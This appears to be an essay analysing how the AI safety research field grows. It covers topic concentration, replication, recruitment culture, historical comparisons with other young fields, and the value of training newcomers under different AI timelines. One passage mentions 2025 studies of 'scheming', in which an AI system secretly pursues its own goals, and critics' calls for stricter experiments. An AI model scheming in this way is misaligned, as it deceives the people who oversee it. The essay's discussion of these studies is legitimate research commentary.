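The conference papers on safety fit this pattern. Five of the 17 topics, led by interpretability and alignment training, account for 81% of the safety papers from 2019 to 2026. The team that classified them concluded that funders should try to improve the quality and variety of the research, not only increase the number of papers and researchers. But much of the work on neglected topics never goes to conferences, so the field as a whole is probably more varied than its conference papers.

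More papers also need more checking. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and nine discussed their limitations in some depth. He calculated that the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%. The study was a pilot for a larger one, and he scored all the papers himself.

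The pilot exaggerates the problem in one respect, because a new paper can seldom cite a replication of results that others haven't seen yet. A better test would count how many of the claims anyone had tried to reproduce two or three years later. The pilot also had no comparison group, and Navaie describes independent verification as limited in mainstream AI research too. He argues that alignment needs a higher standard, because one rare failure can disprove a claim that a model is safe. Replication is a good task for newcomers, and ARENA already includes it in its project week, though it may help a CV less than a new finding would.

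Outreach can also bring in people who hold the right opinions for poor reasons. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes people who are confused by the arguments but come away believing the conclusions. They may do competent engineering, but will find it hard to tell whether a project addresses the problem that brought them into the field.

Ryan Kidd answers the quality objection in *AI safety undervalues founders*. He points out that most clever people do not work on AI safety, and that until recently academics found it hard to relate to their own subjects. New recruits could therefore be as good as the existing researchers. Even if they were worse on average, he expects a larger field would achieve more.

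A simple example shows when he would be right. Suppose 100 researchers each have a 1% chance of an important result in a given year, so the field expects one such result. Another 100 join, each with half that chance. The average falls to 0.75%, but the field now expects 1.5 results a year. This gain would disappear only if supervising the newcomers and reading their papers halved the original researchers' chances. Growth is therefore most harmful when it takes up the best researchers' time, so there is good reason to expand research management along with training places.

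The strongest testimony for training researchers in large numbers comes from Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. He told Bergal that MATS and Redwood represented two different philosophies of how to increase safety research, and that MATS's now looks at least competitive with his own. He said a rule against working on MATS in its early days would have turned out badly wrong. He has less reason to favour MATS than its own staff do, although Redwood hires from its fellows.

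The choice between volume and care also depends on how soon powerful AI is expected. In a footnote to the same 2023 post, MATS says that since summer 2022 it has tried to have as many researchers working in parallel as is prudent, and that slower, more careful work in sequence would make more sense if powerful AI were further away.

### Who gets recruited

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 qualitative study by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors, examines how the field recruits people and decides what counts as knowledge. It covers four activities: career advice and online forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into a single community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. Its members carry its ideas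 into the companies, universities and policy organisations they join.

The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the debates on online forums and decides to work on the risks of AI. She then takes a job at a company building language models and, in her spare time, reads safety papers posted on the same forums. At every step, one community has supplied her reading, career advice and idea of good research, and she may never meet anyone who understands the arguments and rejects them.

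Ahmed has since put the criticism more strongly. The description of her podcast interview *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* calls the field a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency", and traces much of that urgency to American fear of China. On this view, alarming forecasts attract recruits, who produce more alarming forecasts.

Coefficient's own data show how narrow the route into this work was. In 2023 it surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked for the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named an effective altruism conference. Coefficient found respondents partly through the organisations it funds, which would inflate these shares. Of the nine people whose career histories Bergal published, at least five were students at Harvard,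 Oxford or Cambridge. She chose them as examples, so they are not a representative sample, but they show whom a major funder considers successes.

Such recruitment has practical advantages. Alex Altair, who recently hired for a small research team, told Transformer that vetting is much easier when he already knows the applicant. Marius Hobbhahn said waiting three months for a conference decision is like waiting three years elsewhere. But people who share friends, funders and forums may also make the same mistakes. Researchers writing in 2025 compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape language research from about 50 years ago. They feared that a close-knit group already worried about rogue AI would read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted stricter experiments.

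The community has also put off some academics. Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

Field-builders have three replies, and I find the last the most persuasive. First, Ahmed and her co-authors chose not to study neighbouring communities in depth, so their paper cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields. Economists and physicists also recruit their own students and judge one another's work. Second, the community may have less influence than its critics suppose. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* credits the community's culture with driving much of today's research and policymaking, but Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, notes that the US Senate's roadmap on AI drew headlines for its focus on innovation, although it had a section on risks.

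Finally, Bergal writes that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, whereas newcomers now often find the subject directly. Most of the new conference papers come from people with no visible link to the established organisations, and Saphra says universities have no shortage of interested students. The training programmes may now be narrower than the research field. They could correct this by choosing some mentors and application reviewers from outside the community, and by teaching the best criticism of its arguments alongside the arguments.

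### Fields that quarrelled with their neighbours

Antagonising established scientists seriously harmed some earlier fields. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for lessons for the study of AI risk in the history of other young fields. Cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology (the proposed use of tiny machines to build objects atom by atom) both grew very slowly.

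Advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology wrote for the public before they had done much technical work. They got a lot of media attention, which irritated the cryobiologists and chemists who had spent years on related problems, and they dismissed those scientists' work. The scientists shut them out in response. According to one cryonicist, cryobiologists changed the rules of a professional society to keep cryonicists from joining, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. Eric Drexler, who founded molecular nanotechnology, had almost no part in the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, which instead funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

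Muehlhauser warns that these are rough impressions and that both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful. Bioethics also shows that a new field can annoy an established profession and still succeed. Theologians and philosophers began to study questions that American doctors had neglected, and many of the doctors resented this. But when courts and government commissions needed advice in the 1970s, the bioethicists had already studied these questions. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% required one in medical ethics or bioethics. Foundations and other early funders had spent perhaps $10–20 million on the field by the end of the 1970s.

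A third case may be a better model for alignment field-builders. Henry Manne, a legal scholar, spread economic analysis through American law by offering short courses to people who already had authority. He trained law professors, and by 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of his seminars. A similar programme in alignment would spend less on first-year students and more on machine learning professors, who could then supervise their own students.

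Like advocates of cryonics, early advocates of alignment wrote for a general audience, worked mostly outside universities and made claims that established researchers thought absurd. In 2023 Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they didn't know how to write such papers. Yet machine learning researchers never shut alignment out as cryobiologists did with cryonics, and their conferences now accept hundreds of safety papers a year. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* probably helped to prevent that exclusion. The main lesson from Muehlhauser's cases is that a campaign that tells the public about extinction can coexist with good relations with scientists, provided there is already technical work to show them and nobody treats their existing work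 as worthless.

### What a newcomer is worth if powerful AI comes soon

One reader of Bergal's essay, who expected very powerful AI in 2028, thought that perhaps half of those who start studying AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems as researchers. If so, courses and student groups would be training people for work that AI systems could do without them.

Forecasts published in 2026 disagree widely about how much time is left. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. By contrast, researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey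 gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042. They answered before two years of fast progress, and many might give an earlier date now. The forecasts also differ partly because they cover different milestones, since AI could replace programmers long before it could do everything.

Suppose two newcomers start training in January 2027. One trains for a year and then does one unit of useful research a year. The other trains for three years and then does 1.5 units a year. Each stops being useful when AI can do the research as well as they can, which happens in mid-2028 under the early forecast and in January 2042 under the late one.

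| | One year of training | Three years of training |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over in mid-2028 | 0.5 units | 0 |
| AI takes over in January 2042 | 14 units | 18 units |
| Average, if both dates are equally likely | 7.25 units | 9 units |

If training each newcomer takes half a year of an experienced researcher's time, worth half a unit, then under the early forecast the short route produces only as much value as it uses, and the long route produces less than it uses. But someone who thinks both dates are equally likely should still prefer the long route, because nearly all the value comes from the late case.

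That conclusion changes if early research is worth more than later research. With the 20% annual discount from the Center for AI Safety's model, the short route yields slightly more even if AI takes over in 2042, at 3.4 units compared with 3.2. People are also unlikely to stop being useful on a single date. If newcomers could still do half as much useful work for five years after mid-2028, perhaps by choosing problems and checking what AI systems produce, the short route would yield 3 units and the long one about 2.6. People still did those tasks in Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, so for now this seems more realistic than a sudden stop.

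Bergal replies that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. She gives no figures on how common this is, and her examples come from people who succeeded. She concedes that the timing argument counts against programmes for school pupils, though one commenter has seen some pupils contribute within a year. The reader who raised the objection agrees that it applies much less to policy and communications. Another commenter goes further and argues that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand the situation, and very little through research.

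The delay also weakens the objection that growing the field could speed up AI. If a newcomer takes three years to become useful and powerful AI arrives in mid-2028, that person won't have time to make AI more capable either. The two objections are strongest under different forecasts, so a critic who makes both has to explain why the same recruits would have time to speed up AI but not to help with alignment.

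Field-builders can plan for both dates by asking how soon each programme would produce results. In the earlier model of supervision, a trainee takes five years to become a supervisor, so nobody who starts in 2027 would supervise anyone before 2032. Under the early forecast, the field would have to rely on people who already have most of the skills and need only months of preparation, such as experienced engineers, security specialists and machine learning academics. Under the late forecast, neglecting juniors now would leave the field short of supervisors for most of the 2030s.
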